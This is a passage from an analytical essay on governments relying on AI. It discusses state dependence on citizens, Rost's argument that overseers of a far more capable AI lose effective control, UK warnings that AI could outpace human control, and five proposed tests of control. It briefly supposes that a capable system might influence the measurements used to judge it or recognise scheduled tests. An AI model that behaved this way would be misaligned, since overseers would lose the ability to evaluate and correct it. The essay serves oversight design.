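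2. AI can replace much of what citizens provide.
3. Governments have reasons to let this happen, including rivalry with other states, lower costs and tighter control.
4. A state that needs its citizens less has less to lose by neglecting them or reducing their rights.
5. Elections and oversight boards can survive all of this and still have little effect on what the state does.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that states are more responsive to people they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues cite research linking public education and wider political rights to the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. But states have also met their need for labour with slavery and forced conscription, so dependence doesn't guarantee good treatment. Other things protect people too. For example, democracies pay pensions to retired people partly because they vote.

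In the invented country, AI has replaced only some of what citizens provide. The state needs far fewer officials, but people still work in the private sector and pay tax on their wages. In the United States, according to Kulveit and colleagues, workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. The argument becomes much stronger if AI takes over most of that work too. The armed forces also remain human, so keeping AI separate from weapons serves a second purpose. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which gives the government a reason to fear losing the public's support.

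Governments may well be willing to give up their dependence on taxpayers. The United Arab Emirates already assesses its ministers on how quickly they adopt AI, and any finance minister would welcome revenue that doesn't come from voters.

To support the claim that such a state would neglect its citizens, Kulveit and colleagues compare it with rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other income from abroad. These governments can do without broad taxation, so citizens have less reason to take part in politics, and they use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and many of the countries now adopting AI have them too.

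Political scientists also disagree about how much harm oil does. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found, using data going back to 1800, that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over revenue that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, the danger depends on whether the money goes directly to the state. That favours Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since they expect governments to tax AI profits.

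AI could be worse than oil in one respect. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to staff the police and ministries, and they can refuse orders. An AI could replace them as well as the taxpayers. But rentier states are often generous to their citizens, so people who lose influence don't necessarily become poor, though they have little recourse if the generosity stops.

The claim about surviving oversight bodies matters most for the supervised arrangement. Suppose the invented country comes to rely on taxes from data centres, and a cold winter forces it to ration electricity. A data centre pays €50 million a week in tax, and a town that uses the same amount of electricity pays €2 million. An AI instructed to protect public revenue would cut off the town. The technicians would find that it had followed its instructions, the auditors would find the figures correct, and nobody would have meant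 the town any harm.

But the townspeople could still vote. If the election can really change the AI's instructions, a government that leaves them in the cold has a good reason to put homes first next winter. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also need to show that elections would lose their force. They suggest that laws could become too complicated for citizens to understand, that politicians could depend on AI for advice, and that surveillance could stop protests before they begin. All of these are possible, but none follows from the loss of tax revenue alone.

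Another objection is that society's other institutions would correct the problem. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state can tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state just when the state no longer depends on them. They concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment, and they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Their argument doesn't show that the invented country would abandon its people, but it gives the country a reason to watch where its revenue comes from as well as how its AI behaves.

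### Overseeing something far more capable

Elections and ministers can restrain an AI only if people can judge what it is doing. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that rulers and the people they govern have roughly similar minds. Rost imagines a superintelligent system that has limited legal powers and is at least trying to do its job, and concludes that it still fails four of six conditions for acceptable government. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, by limiting the system's remit and helping the rest of the government survive its breakdown. Rost thinks the other two need new political theory. Citizens could not assess reasons that no human mind can follow, and they would live under a power they could not effectively contest, even if it never mistreated them.

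Rost also argues that safeguards which now back each other up would fail together if the AI were far more capable. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor and choose someone else when the term ends. Every such check on the AI would depend on the same overseers, who could no longer tell whether it was doing well. Adding more checks would then help little, because they would all share this weakness.

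Yet legislatures and courts routinely control experts they don't fully understand. Few members of parliament could run a central bank's economic models, but they can see whether inflation is close to its target. In a 2016 case that Rost describes, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The developer kept its method secret, but the court still limited how judges could use the score. They could take it into account but not let it determine the sentence, and it had to come with warnings about the tool's limits.

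Rost answers that the gap in these cases is small. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and a judge can still form an independent opinion of a defendant. A superintelligent system could also influence the measurements people use to assess it. That is a fair point, but Rost calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so it is true by definition that a radical gap defeats safeguards that rely on evaluation. The important question is whether a particular AI has reached that point on a particular subject. A governing AI's plans for the electricity grid might be incomprehensible even if its pension decisions are quite easy to judge.

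Some safeguards don't require anyone to evaluate a ruler's decisions. Ancient Rome sometimes gave a dictator full powers in an emergency, but for no more than six months. The Senate could tell when the term was over without understanding military strategy as well as Cincinnatus did. A legislature can likewise let an AI's mandate expire unless it votes to renew it, or forbid the AI to interfere with the courts. But somebody has to enforce these limits. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, and Rost attributes the success of the Roman system partly to social pressure and the prospect of consequences, neither of which might influence an AI. So legislatures and courts are good evidence that control doesn't require full understanding, but rules of this kind work only if the AI accepts them or can't get around them.

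Britain's government has begun to worry about the gap between supervision and control. On 29 November 2026, the directors of the UK AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute believes, though it remains "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also sees no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). One reason for concern is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models.

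The warning is a judgment about advanced AI in general, and the institute is open about its uncertainty, but some of its measurements show rapid change. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. Over a four-year term of office, the length would grow 64-fold if it doubled every eight months, and nearly 800-fold if it doubled every five. These measurements cover hacking, not governing, and the trend may not last. But a parliament that designed its oversight around the AI it had on election day could be supervising a very different system by the next election.

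Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a compact in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles, the first of which is that AI should follow people's wishes, and that people should be able to notice when it doesn't and intervene. But President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Even an excellent president would be a weak safeguard, because they would have no more hours in the day than the invented country's minister.

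### Five tests of control

A government can easily claim that people are in control, so tests that outsiders can observe are useful. People who control a governing AI should be able to set its goals, understand its reasons, contest and reverse its decisions, and replace the system.

| Ability | Possible test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Set goals | Parliament adopts a goal that the AI advised against | Reports mention the new goal, but decisions stay the same |
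| Understand reasons | Ministers predict the AI's decisions in altered cases | They do little better than guessing |
| Contest a decision | Auditors follow appeals from people without lawyers | People win appeals, but the same mistake continues |
| Reverse it | Officials undo a sample of past orders | Nobody can undo them in time to help |
| Replace the system | Officials or a different AI take over one function | The function stops, or only the old AI can explain it |

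**Setting goals.** The test should use a goal that the AI opposed, because an AI that follows only instructions it agrees with would pass a test based on a goal it shared. For example, parliament might decide that rural patients must wait no longer than city patients, even if the average wait rises. Three months later, auditors could check whether staff and money had moved to rural areas. They would have to use figures that the AI didn't produce.

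To test whether a minister understands the AI's reasons, an auditor could take ten past orders, change one important fact in each and ask the minister whether the AI would still issue it. The auditor would then run the altered cases through the AI to check the answers. A minister who guessed would get at least nine right only about 1 per cent of the time. Asking ministers directly whether they understand the AI would be useless, since they would say yes. The test also covers tracing, which requires somebody who understands how the system behaves.

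**Contesting a decision.** In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for focusing on the professional who uses an AI and neglecting the person affected. Ji mainly discusses large personal choices, such as careers, and warns that people can seem to have a choice while losing the ability to question or revise it. The same can happen to a benefit claimant with an appeal button. Auditors should check how long appeals take, whether a person with authority reconsiders the case, and whether a successful appeal corrects the same error for everyone else. Robodebt would have failed the last check because officials corrected individual debts but kept using the method that produced them.

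Officials might reopen a port within a day of an AI closing it, but they can't restore the health of a patient who went without insulin in the meantime. Testing whether a decision can be reversed therefore also identifies decisions, such as deportations, that people need to make before the AI acts, because a right to reverse them comes too late.

Whether a state can replace the system depends on whether it can still do the work without it. Having staff carry out each function manually for a week would provide some evidence of this. Parliament should also try a system from another company, although changing supplier, as the Pentagon did, doesn't end a state's dependence on AI. It must also be possible to replace the people who write the AI's instructions, or an election could change the ministers without changing the actual policy.

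The invented country would probably fail the test of understanding, because a single minister approves its 20 orders. Doing well on the other tests can't make up for this, since ministers who don't understand an order may not know they should reverse it. The country should repeat the tests whenever it installs a new version of the AI, and at random times in between, since a capable system might recognise a scheduled test. The law could also set out in advance what happens after a failure. For example, if ministers can't predict the AI's port closures, the power to close ports could return to them automatically until they can.
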